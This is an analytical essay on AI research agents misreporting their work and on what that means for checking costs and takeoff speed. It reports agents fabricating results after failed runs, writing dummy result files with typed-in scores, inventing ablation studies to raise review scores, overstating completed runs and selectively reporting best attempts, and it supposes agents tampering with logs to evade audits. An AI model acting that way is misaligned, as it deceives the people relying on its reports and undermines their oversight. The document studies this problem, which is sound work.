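# Fabrication by AI agents as a limit on automating AI research and on the speed of takeoff

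## What fabrication by AI agents is and how it could slow AI research

AI agents are programs in which a language model takes actions, such as running code or searching the web, to pursue a goal. A research agent plans, runs and reports research with little or no human help. AI companies hope such agents will do much of the work of improving AI, and forecasts of very fast AI progress often depend on this happening. But research agents sometimes report work they never did.

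*MLR-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on carrying out open-ended machine-learning research and writing it up, includes a clear example of fabrication. When a coding agent's experimental run failed, the agent generated simulated results instead of stopping or reporting the failure, and those results went into the paper. The evidence for this came from the execution log, a running record of what the program did, because the paper alone would not have been enough to establish what happened.

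The agents in that test are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine recent agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check. An integrity check tests whether a report matches the artefacts, meaning the code, logs and result files that an agent leaves behind. It does not assess the quality of the science.

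### What counts as misreporting

Misreporting is the umbrella term here for fabrication, misattribution, selective reporting and false claims of completed work.

Fabrication means reporting a result, source or piece of work that the agent never produced. The simulated results above are one case. *EXP-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents can conduct the experiments in AI research papers, describes another. One agent's script ran the evaluation programs and then wrote dummy results files with the scores typed in. A report based on such files will match them, so an auditor can detect the fabrication only from the script and the log.

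Misattribution means reporting a real number as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced numbers from the *Into the Unknown* papers back to the agents' files. One paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum gates it needed by a factor of 1.57, but in the files 1.57 was the time in seconds that one step had taken. Another paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the score of the baseline, the existing method that the new one was supposed to beat.

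Selective reporting means running many attempts and reporting the best without saying so. Even if every number is accurate, the report misleads, because the best of fifty noisy runs makes the method look better than it is. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 evaluation by Owen in which agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all.

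A false claim of completed work overstates how much the agent did, often only slightly. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data, but the logs show 320. Another reported ten repeat runs from different random starting points, but the agent had done nine. An agent that runs 320 of 400 passes has done incomplete work and one that runs none has invented it, but there is no natural point between the two at which overstatement becomes fabrication.

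Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend, overlaps with fabrication but is distinct from it. An agent that rewrites the test that scores it and says so in its report has hacked the reward without misreporting anything. But the two often coincide. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), when an automated reviewer criticized a paper for having too few ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. Studies define reward hacking differently, so their findings are not always comparable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts a paper as reward hacking only if it deceives the grader into rewarding a marketable but unsupported result.

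An honest error is a wrong or failed result that the report describes faithfully. If a bug in the code halves an error rate and the paper reports the halved figure along with the code that produced it, the result is wrong but the paper accurately reports what the code produced. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and its scoring rules treat disclosed failures differently from false claims. An agent whose run runs out of memory or time keeps partial credit if it says so, but one that announces "reproduced" while the measured value is blank gets zero. In one of the *Into the Unknown* runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found that its method lost to the baseline on the full dataset and did worse on all three materials it was meant to transfer to. It rightly disclosed those shortfalls in its paper.

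Auditors can also mistake a real result for a fabricated one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that a number's absence from the files is not proof of fabrication, because the agent may have computed it without saving it.

None of these definitions depends on whether the agent meant to deceive, which is hard to know in practice. In one project, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the script that launched the experiments included only one setting. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the same script, so it reported "41/41" runs complete although four planned runs had never started. This looks more like a bad checklist than a lie. The simulated results in *MLR-Bench* are harder to excuse. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce physics papers, attributes invented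 data partly to "instruction drift", in which an agent becomes less likely to follow an early rule against hard-coded outputs as a long run goes on.

Why an agent fabricates hardly affects how much the fabrication slows research. A team that plans its next month around an experiment that never ran loses the month whether the agent was careless or deceptive, and an auditor can find the mismatch from the report and the artefacts alone. Intent matters more for how far to trust the audits. An agent trying to avoid detection might tamper with the logs that a careless agent would leave intact, and the measured rates of fabrication would then be too low.

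### Where a false report can enter a project

Suppose a company asks a research agent to find out whether a new way of filtering training data makes a small language model better at arithmetic.

The agent first reads the literature, proposes a filter and claims that nobody has tried it. That claim may rest on a paper that does not exist or a search that the agent never ran. A researcher who knows the subfield can easily catch this, but the agent's own system may not check for it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process and found that only 38% reported any method for checking novelty.

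The next risk is that the code implements a different method from the one the paper describes. Lee and colleagues' automated judge found a paper that described a model term that the final simulation never applied. An engineer or a second agent can find such a mismatch by comparing the paper with the code, if someone asks them to.

Agents tend to start inventing entire results when they run the experiment. *PRBench* describes agents that write plausible simulation code, run into errors, slow runs or calculations that don't converge, and then produce files in the required format with made-up data. In one condensed-matter physics task, several of the resulting figures were wrong by orders of magnitude, which an expert would notice. But a made-up score of 71% on an arithmetic test, when the true score was 68%, would look ordinary. The best check at this stage is probably a record that the agent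 does not write, such as the computing cluster's log of which processors were busy and when.

By the time an agent analyzes its results, it may have forty runs on disk. It can report only the luckiest one, or copy a number from the wrong row. Catching this requires the full set of runs, because the reported number may come from a genuine run.

The agent then writes the report, and it can introduce new falsehoods even if all the earlier work was sound. The invented ablation studies in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* appeared at this stage, during revision. Reviewers had no reliable way to detect them, and a human author would have had to check all the result files by hand. Checking is even harder for outsiders. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

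Finally, someone decides whether to build on the result, in this case by using the filter to train a larger model. This is the last point at which a false report is easy to catch. After that, the most likely sign of a problem is a disappointing result from a later, more expensive experiment, and the team then has to work out which of its assumptions was wrong.

Another AI agent can check the work before it reaches the person making that decision. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran, a supervising agent assigned work to subagents and had explicit instructions to double-check what came back. In the logs, the researchers found five cases of subagents inventing or misrepresenting results. The supervising agent had caught all five, and none reached the final drafts. Five is a small number, and the supervisor had been told to double-check, but the result shows that people don't have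 to catch every fabrication themselves.

### Terms used in forecasts of AI progress

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, uses "automation of AI research" to mean any use of AI that speeds up the scientific and engineering work of improving AI, from a coding assistant to a process that AI systems drive from end to end. The research speed-up is how many times faster research proceeds with AI help than without it. With a speed-up of two, a year's progress takes six months.

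Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capabilities rise once AI does much of the research that improves AI. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about it. In one scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, AI speeds up research by perhaps 20% at first, better systems then automate more of the work, and the speedup grows to ten, a hundred and then a thousand times. In another, automation spreads, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the acceleration. A third is based on Amdahl's law from computer science, which holds that speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to limit the overall speed. Checking agents' work is an obvious candidate for one of those remaining parts.

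Forecasters also need to measure how capable AI systems are. One measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks time horizons, which are popular for forecasting because their trend is fairly steady. Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score per model. Forecasters can use it to follow progress over many years, even as individual tests become too easy to be informative.

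Both measure what models can do, and neither was designed to measure whether a model reports its work truthfully. Toner and colleagues add that evaluations in general contain too few "messy" tasks, which have vague specifications and no easy test of success. False reports are also hardest to spot on these tasks.

### How false reports could slow research

False reports can slow research in three ways: people and agents waste effort building on them, people spend time checking for them, and people withhold tasks from agents they do not trust.

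The most visible harm is wasted work. If the arithmetic filter does not work, the computing time spent on the larger model is wasted, as are the weeks spent finding out why. A false negative can do more harm than a false positive, because researchers may never return to a good idea that was wrongly reported to fail, whereas a false success at least gets tested when somebody tries to use it.

Checking takes time even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that traces numbers in a paper to the agent's result files. It could certify only about a quarter of the claims. Human readers found that most of the others were supported too, but a person still has to check them. If a person must check every project, and checking takes a tenth of the time the project used to take, that person's projects can go at most ten times as fast as before, however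 fast the agents become.

A count of false results doesn't include the tasks that companies withhold from agents. A company that lets agents tune existing code but not run whole projects may see very little fabrication and very little acceleration. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much computing power companies give to experiments designed mainly by AI and to those designed mainly by people, as a sign of how far their leaders trust the agents' research judgement. This comparison would presumably also reflect distrust of the agents' reports.

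Reducing one of these losses can increase another. More checking means less wasted work, and keeping agents away from risky tasks reduces both checking and waste. Adding up the worst-case estimate for each loss would therefore overstate the total, and the fabrication rate alone is not enough to work out how much progress a company loses.

The size of the slowdown from fabrication depends on how often agents misreport, how many false reports go undetected until someone builds on them, and how much effort it takes to stop the rest.

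It is also unclear whether forecasts of takeoff already include that drag. A forecast based on the speed-up researchers actually get includes some of it, because they already spend time checking output and throwing away what is bad. A forecast that predicts automated research directly from test scores may have left it out. Kirgis and colleagues note that many forecasts assume researchers will hand entire projects to agents and judge the results. Under that assumption, the time and effort needed to judge them is rather important.

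Some of the newest agents pass integrity checks that older ones always failed. Whether this fall in fabrication should change a forecast of takeoff speed depends on what the forecaster had assumed. Forecasters who expected models to become more reliable as they became more capable have already counted this improvement, and counting it again would make takeoff look faster than the evidence warrants. But it gives those who treated unreliability as a lasting obstacle a reason to expect faster progress.

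## What false results cost a research programme

How much a research programme loses to false results depends largely on how many of its claimed gains are real. Suppose an agent tries many ideas for improving a model, such as different filters for its training data, and reports some of them as successes. Let p be the share of ideas that work, s the chance that the agent reports a working idea as working, and f the chance that it reports a useless idea as working. The share of claimed gains that are real is then

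ps / (ps + f(1 − p))

Here ps is the share of all trials that end in a true claim, and f(1 − p) is the share that end in a false one.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied this formula to published science, mainly medicine. It used a study's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) for s and the significance threshold, usually 0.05, for f. For research agents, f has to include bugs that make a method look better than it is, numbers copied from the wrong row and results the agent made up, as well as chance.

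### An illustration with 100 ideas

The numbers here are illustrative. Out of 100 ideas, 10 work (p = 0.1), and the agent reports 8 of those as working (s = 0.8). A reliable agent (f = 0.05) also claims success for an average of 4.5 of the 90 ideas that don't work, so 64% of its claims are true. An unreliable agent (f = 0.3) claims success for an average of 27 of those 90, so only 23% of its claims are true.

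In the test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, failed the integrity check on 4 of its 15 papers, and six of the nine agents failed on all 15. These failure rates don't measure f, because a paper can fail for one misdescribed step even if its main result is right.

An agent can also reach f = 0.3 without inventing anything. If the reliable agent tries each idea seven times and reports any success, its chance of making a false claim about a useless idea is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) uses the same kind of expression for picking the best of many analyses, and argues that generative AI makes the extra attempts take almost no effort. Retrying also catches nearly every idea that works, so 27% of the claims would be real instead of 23%.

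The share of claims that are false also depends on the quality of the ideas tested. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a hypothetical automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. With the numbers above, the reliable agent would make 250 claims, of which 160 would be real. If the team tested weaker ideas because trials were easy to run, and only 1% of those ideas worked, the agent would make 115 claims, of which 16 would be real. A low success rate is plausible for this kind of search. An agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments on training a small language model and found 20 improvements, about 3% (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster, so the changes were useful as a set, though some may not have helped individually.

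Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed with Ioannidis that false claims were more common than many people suspected. But they called his argument partly circular, because his model did not let any study provide more than modest evidence. The 64% and 23% figures here likewise depend on the chosen inputs. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses another simplification, that ideas either work or don't. Gains in AI vary in size, and whether a filter that adds a tenth of a point "works" depends on what it costs to run.

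In his reply under the same title, Ioannidis (2007) pointed out that even perfect experiments would raise the share of findings that are true only to R/(R + u). R is the ratio of working to useless ideas, here 1 to 9, and u is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that someone reports as findings anyway. If false reporting explains the whole difference between an f of 0.05 and one of 0.3, u is about 0.26 and the ceiling is about 30%. Larger test sets can't raise this ceiling, because they don't affect results that never came from an experiment.

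### Human hours per real gain

If people ran the trials themselves at 10 hours each, 100 trials would take 1,000 hours and produce eight real gains, or one per 125 hours. Suppose instead that agents run the trials without any human time, and a person spends 5 hours checking each claim. The reliable agent makes 12.5 claims, which take 62.5 hours to check, or 7.8 hours per real gain. The unreliable agent makes 35 claims, which take 175 hours, or 21.9 hours per real gain. The reliable agent cuts human time per gain by a factor of 16, and the unreliable one by a factor of 5.7.

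So an agent whose claims are mostly false can still be well worth using if someone checks them. Even an agent that made no false claims would save only a factor of 25, because a person would still have to check its eight true ones.

The assumption that agents' trials take no human time is generous. If a person spends half an hour setting up each trial, the savings fall to a factor of 8.9 for the reliable agent and 4.4 for the unreliable one. In some work, the human time required may cancel the benefit entirely. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses a METR trial in which AI tools made software developers 19% slower, although they believed they were 20% faster. The paper attributes the slowdown to tasks that were unfamiliar to the AI, so specifying and checking the work took longer than the AI saved. The result is now old, and METR could not get a reliable update in 2026 because developers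 refused to work without AI.

More recent survey evidence suggests that checking AI output usually takes up part of the time AI saves. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The figure leaves out anyone who spent all the saved time checking, since they would not have reported a saving.

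How much such savings would speed up AI progress also depends on the feedback loops that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

### Cheap checks and expensive checks

Five hours per check is an arbitrary figure, and the result changes a lot with it. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Hours to check a claim | Reliable agent: human hours per real gain | Reliable agent: saving | Unreliable agent: human hours per real gain | Unreliable agent: saving |
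|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 160 times | 2.2 | 57 times |
| 5 | 7.8 | 16 times | 21.9 | 5.7 times |
| 10 | 15.6 | 8 times | 43.8 | 2.9 times |
| 40 | 62.5 | 2 times | 175 | none (slower than no agent) |

The unreliable agent takes 2.8 times as many human hours per gain as a reliable one, however long a check takes. When a check takes half an hour, the difference per gain is under an hour and a half. When a check takes 40 hours, the difference is more than 100 hours, and people would do better to run the trials themselves.

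A claimed training gain takes little human time to check. Someone can rerun the training and measure the result on held-out data, which the agent did not use in its search. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes agents competing to reduce the number of training steps that a small language model needs to reach a fixed level of error. A record counts only if it holds on average over eight runs. The agents in *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) improved the main metric on held-out data in 28 of 100 machine-learning pipelines, and a person can see which 28 without following the agents' reasoning. Mathematical results can be even easier to check, because a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language. Ding and colleagues rank checks from strong to weak, with proof checkers at the top, then tests that run code and physical measurements, and human judgement and a model's own assessment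 near the bottom.

A claim about why a method works is much harder to check. If an agent says its filter helps because it removes confusing examples, rerunning the training shows only that the filter helps. The checker has to think of other explanations, such as the filter leaving more short examples, and design experiments to rule them out. A claim that a model is safe is even harder to check, because it covers situations that nobody has tested.

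With this kind of claim, the checker also has to follow the argument. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), checking takes more effort when the work involves deeper reasoning, since a checker who skips steps can miss errors that compound. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) adds that checking takes longer when the claim is new, the evidence is thin, the stakes are high or the checker is not an expert. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads the company's Co-Scientist research agent, says that one hallucinated claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output.

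Even a simple training gain is harder to check when the claim is about the idea, not just the code. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write many separate programs for the same ideas on classification tasks, under two sets of working conditions. In the final test, the programs that had scored best in development beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 percentage points under one set of conditions and 0.80 under the other. Fresh programs for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35 points, respectively. A few tasks account for much of this gap. Rerunning the winning code will not reveal the gap, which is a problem for a company that wants to use the idea in a larger model.

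Several people may also repeat the same check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) notes that each reader who needs to verify a result has to reconstruct the argument. If five teams each spend 5 hours on every claim, a real gain from the unreliable agent takes 109 human hours, only slightly less than the 125 hours it takes without agents.

In Achim's theoretical model of peer review, as research becomes easier to produce, weak researchers can better imitate strong ones, so reviewers spend more of their time on poor work and volunteer less time. Beyond a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops rising and can fall, even if editors assign reviews as well as possible. This applies less to an AI company, which can pay its reviewers and inspect its agents' logs. In the same model, making research easier to produce never reduces verified knowledge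 if editors can see the quality of the work directly. That is a good argument for integrity checks, which give a company some information about quality before an expert spends a day on the science.

### Results that build on one another

False results do more damage when later work depends on them. Suppose a team adopts a data filter, tunes a training schedule for the filtered data and then chooses a model size based on both. If nobody checks the results, all three are sound 26% of the time with the reliable agent (0.64³) and 1% of the time with the unreliable one (0.23³).

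Checking each result before building on it helps a lot, but the hours calculated above are for a checker who never makes a mistake. Suppose the checker accepts every true claim and one in ten false ones. Then 95% of the reliable agent's accepted claims are true, and 75% of the unreliable agent's. The chance that all three results are sound rises to 85% for the reliable agent and 42% for the unreliable one. Even with a fairly good checker, the unreliable agent's three-step project is more likely than not to contain a false result.

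The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If one faulty test set caused all the false claims, the three results would tend to be right or wrong together, and the unreliable agent's chain could be sound up to 23% of the time. The team can still discover an earlier error when a later result is disappointing, but not if the agent invents results when an experiment goes badly.

Independence matters even more when a team repeats a trial to check it. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula to repeated studies. By the same reasoning, an idea that succeeds in two independent trials has a 97% chance of really working with the reliable agent and a 44% chance with the unreliable one. A third success raises the unreliable agent's figure to 68%. However, Moonesinghe and colleagues assumed identical, independent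 studies with no selective reporting. An agent that runs all three trials might repeat the same bug in each. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that successes sharing a model, a shortcut or a contaminated dataset are correlated, so each extra one adds less evidence.

### Missed gains and the cost of reruns

Checking claimed gains doesn't recover working ideas that the agent wrongly reports as failures. In the illustration, the agent misses two of the ten working ideas. To find them, people would have to check all 87.5 of the reliable agent's reported failures. At 5 hours each, that would take about 438 human hours, or 219 per recovered gain. People would find new gains faster by searching by hand.

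These losses are easy to overlook because they only modestly raise the human hours spent per real gain. If s falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the programme finds half as many real gains, but the reliable agent's human hours per real gain rise only from 7.8 to 10.6.

Ioannidis called the loss of true findings "reverse bias" and thought it was probably less common than bias towards positive results. Reverse bias may be more common with agents, which can repeat the same coding mistake many times without noticing. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent used an outdated setting that caused an error, and its own code hid the error. The agent then wrote nearly the same program 72 more times, and only 2 of its 74 attempts were valid. With a helper that recorded the error and banned the setting, 31 of 39 attempts were valid and the agent found a better solution.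 This is a single case study, but anyone who saw only the failed attempts might have concluded that the ideas didn't work.

Stricter standards can also cause missed gains. Ning and colleagues let the selection process keep the baseline instead of always adopting a new idea. The share of tasks on which the process adopted a harmful idea fell from 33% to 17% under one set of working conditions and from 22% to 11% under the other, but it also rejected a real improvement on 28% and 17% of tasks, respectively. There were only 18 tasks, so these differences amount to a few tasks each, though one would expect such a trade-off.

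Reruns reduce both kinds of error, but they use computing power. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) used eight random seeds, or starting points, per task to test whether an agent had improved itself, and nearly all the variation between tasks was noise. The next test used 48 seeds per task and found that the share of episodes completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. But more seeds don't always help. Between 69% and 83% of the programs that Ning and colleagues tested scored the same with all three seeds, so learning more about those ideas meant writing new programs.

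Automatic checkers could save human time, but the reruns would still use computing power. If each claim needs eight reruns and each rerun uses as much computing power as the original trial, checking the reliable agent's claims takes 100 runs, as many as the search, while checking the unreliable agent's claims takes 280. Both agents end up with eight real gains, but the unreliable one uses almost twice as much computing power in total. A team can narrow the difference by dropping a claim as soon as its first few reruns fail.

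## What unreliable research does in models of AI takeoff

False results waste time and computing power, but their effect on takeoff depends on how they change the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Cunningham and eight other economists built a series of models of this loop and worked out when it becomes strong enough to drive progress by itself.

### The feedback loop

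The loop starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Higher efficiency lets the company train more capable models with the same computing power. Those models do more research, which raises efficiency further.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. The loop produces self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or compute, if

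return to R&D × elasticity of research effort to capabilities × elasticity of capabilities to efficiency > 1

The return to R&D is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It accounts for researchers finding the easy improvements first. Research effort combines the work of people and AI systems with the compute used in experiments. If the product is below 1, AI still makes research faster, but progress slows unless the company keeps adding staff and compute.

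Cunningham and colleagues put the return to R&D at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency at about 6.5, based on the relationship between models' training compute and their ECI scores. At that value, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same.

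With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). At that rate, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort. In the past, doubling efficiency has taken about that much of an increase in research effort.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per ECI point. Engineers at Anthropic, surveyed for the company's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, said that Claude made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, alongside Anthropic's coding agent, there was no conclusive evidence of any speed-up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points works out at 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%, so the loop would not sustain itself.

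### How far to trust the 9% and the 15%

The 9% may well be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold speed-up over the same 16 points would be only 4% per point. Total research effort would also rise by less than the survey figures, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

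But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the current figure may be higher. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit from each further gain in capability is still rising.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they cite puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If the other inputs stay the same, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9%. But research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold if efficiency growth did not speed up too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The threshold would also be higher if, as some evidence suggests, many algorithmic improvements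 give their full benefit only in larger training runs.

Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They considered the most uncertain part of the loop to be the effect of AI capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the part that unreliable research would affect.

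### Growth spurts where checking is cheap

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research that takes few resources to verify, such as making a trained model run faster. They expect it to help less with designing new architectures, the basic structures of models, because testing those takes a lot of resources. This imbalance can cause a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

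Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and agents can improve only the first. If they make it ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If they make it a thousand times as efficient, the total is still just over 50, so further progress depends on the second process. A spurt of progress can also end because the first process has a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

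Misreporting makes such spurts more likely. A company can quickly discard a false claim about running speed, so it can use agents for that work even if they often make things up. It has much more reason to keep them away from architecture research, where a false claim might waste weeks of computing time.

Progress can stall even when results are easy to check, however. METR gave agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and checked the solutions they found along the way. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents seem to have run out of easy ideas on a task where trusting their results was hardly an issue.

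### Adding the usable share

Cunningham and colleagues' model has no term for false results. A simple way to add one, which is not in their paper, is to write research effort as

research effort = human work + q × AI work

Here q is the usable share, the fraction of AI research output that is still valuable once false results are removed. It differs from the share of claims that are real because agents also produce code, data and reports of failure, and because a false claim that someone catches in an hour does less harm than one a team builds on for a month.

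Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use a very similar expression for the whole economy. They multiply the work of AI agents by a "verifiable share" and add this to human work on measurable tasks. The share counts only tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to check, so a correct result that nobody can check adds nothing. In their model, unverified work also does damage by using up resources and creating risks. The usable share, q, can account for damage too. It is zero if an agent's false results do as much harm as its true results do good.

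The table shows the effect of a constant q in an invented example. Human work stays at 100 units, and AI work grows by 20% with each ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that implies growth of roughly 15% to 30% per point, so 20% is plausible. The example ignores the computing power needed for experiments. Including it would lower all the percentages.

| AI work, in units | Growth in research effort per ECI point if q = 1 | Growth in research effort per ECI point if q = 0.6 |
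|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| 300 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| 500 | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | 19.7% |

**A low q weakens the feedback while people do much of the work.** When people and agents each do 100 units of work, an extra ECI point raises research effort by 10% if all the agents' output is usable, but by 7.5% if 60% of it is. The gain is smaller because agents contribute a smaller share of the usable work.

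This delays the point at which the loop sustains itself. With q = 1, growth reaches 15% per point when agents do 300 units of work. With q = 0.6, they have to do 500 units, which takes another 2.8 ECI points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so the delay is about three upgrades of that size. It could be much longer if the supply of new compute ran out before the threshold was reached, because until then progress depends on outside inputs. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

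**Once AI does nearly all the work, a constant q cancels out.** When agents do 10,000 units of work, an extra ECI point raises research effort by almost the same percentage with either value of q, because losing 40% of the output both before and after an improvement doesn't change the percentage gain. So a constant rate of fabrication can't keep a fully automated loop below the threshold.

Unreliable research makes every stage of a takeoff take longer. If discoveries arrive in proportion to research effort, a takeoff that would take 12 months with q = 1 would take 20 months with q = 0.6. The difference is smaller if doubling the effort less than doubles the number of discoveries, as often happens when many researchers work on the same problems.

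How fast AI work grows matters more at this stage. If it grew by 15% per ECI point instead of 20%, even perfectly honest agents doing all the research would only just bring the loop to the threshold.

**If a person has to check every result, checking capacity limits the rate of research.** Suppose a company has 50 people who each spend 150 hours a month checking results, at five hours per result. They can check 1,500 results a month, whether the agents produce 1,500 or 15,000. A constant q does not cancel here, because the company gets 900 usable results a month if 60% of the checked results hold up and 1,350 if 90% do. Apart from raising q, more capable agents speed up research only if they make checking faster or produce more valuable results.

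Catalini and colleagues argue that human capacity to verify AI output will limit the value the economy gets from it, and that AI checkers are a poor substitute because they can share the blind spots of the systems they check. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions the difficulty of scaling up evaluation at the required quality as one reason self-improvement might fizzle out. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that people will remain the "verification layer of last resort" for some time.

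But a strict cap seems unlikely for AI research as a whole. A computer can rerun a training experiment without human supervision, and another agent can catch fabrications, as the supervising agent did in Kirgis and colleagues' projects. The cap is more plausible for claims that a model is safe, or for explanations of why a method works. As a safety measure, a company could also require a person to approve every change to its models. The cap would then apply no matter how honest the agents were.

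### What happens when agents become more reliable

Unlike a constant q, a rising q makes agents' usable output grow even if they do no more work. If q rises from 0.6 to 0.9 over 15 ECI points, that alone multiplies usable AI output by 1.5. This adds about 2.7 percentage points of growth per ECI point once AI does nearly all the research, and about half as much if AI does half of the useful work.

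Even the full 2.7 percentage points would close less than half of the gap between 9% and 15%. The gain is also temporary, because it ends when q reaches 1. Raising q from 0.9 to 1 adds only 11% more usable output in total, or about 0.7 percentage points per ECI point if the increase takes another 15 ECI points.

The effect is larger if research projects depend on long chains of results. Suppose a project is usable only if three successive results are all sound. If errors are independent and nobody checks the results along the way, raising the usable share of individual results from 60% to 90% raises the usable share of projects from 22% to 73%, or by about 8 percentage points per ECI point. Fabrication rates for short, separate tasks could therefore be a poor guide to how much a company gains from more reliable agents. Checking intermediate results would shrink this gain, because fewer projects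 would fail even with less reliable agents.

Simply adding any of these figures to the 9% would be a mistake, because that estimate comes from speed-ups that engineers reported, and they presumably accounted for the time they spent discarding bad output. If agents became more reliable between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, the 9% already includes the benefit.

Past gains in reliability could even be a reason to expect slower growth later. If q rose from 0.6 to 0.9 over those 16 points and AI did nearly all the work, about 2.5 of the 9 percentage points came from better reliability and would disappear once q levelled off. But people still did much of the work, so the contribution was probably smaller.

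Engineers also can't account for false results they haven't noticed, so some of the fourfold speed-up they reported may come from research that will turn out to be worthless.

Spending data would have a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the value of AI to research partly from the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI models, assuming that companies spend money where it does the most good. A company that believed false reports from its agents would spend too much on running them, and the estimate would be too high.

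### Losses and delays in the development process

A constant q cancels out because it removes the same share of everything that agents produce. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the loss differently, and in that model a constant loss can prevent takeoff.

Burtsev starts with the gain, a, which measures how strongly an improvement in AI would raise research productivity if a company could make full use of it. Only a fraction χ (the Greek letter chi) of this gain survives evaluation, integration, training and deployment. It takes effect after a delay, τ (tau), and further progress meanwhile becomes harder at a rate σ (sigma). Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if

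χa / σ > 1

This is close to the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived independently. Burtsev's χ can be low in a highly automated process if much of the output fails evaluation, and it can be high in a process that involves many people if they evaluate and use the agents' work efficiently.

Suppose a is 1.5 times σ. If the whole gain survived, the ratio would be 1.5 and improvements would build on one another. If only 60% of the gain survived, the ratio would fall to 0.9 and the effects of each improvement would fade.

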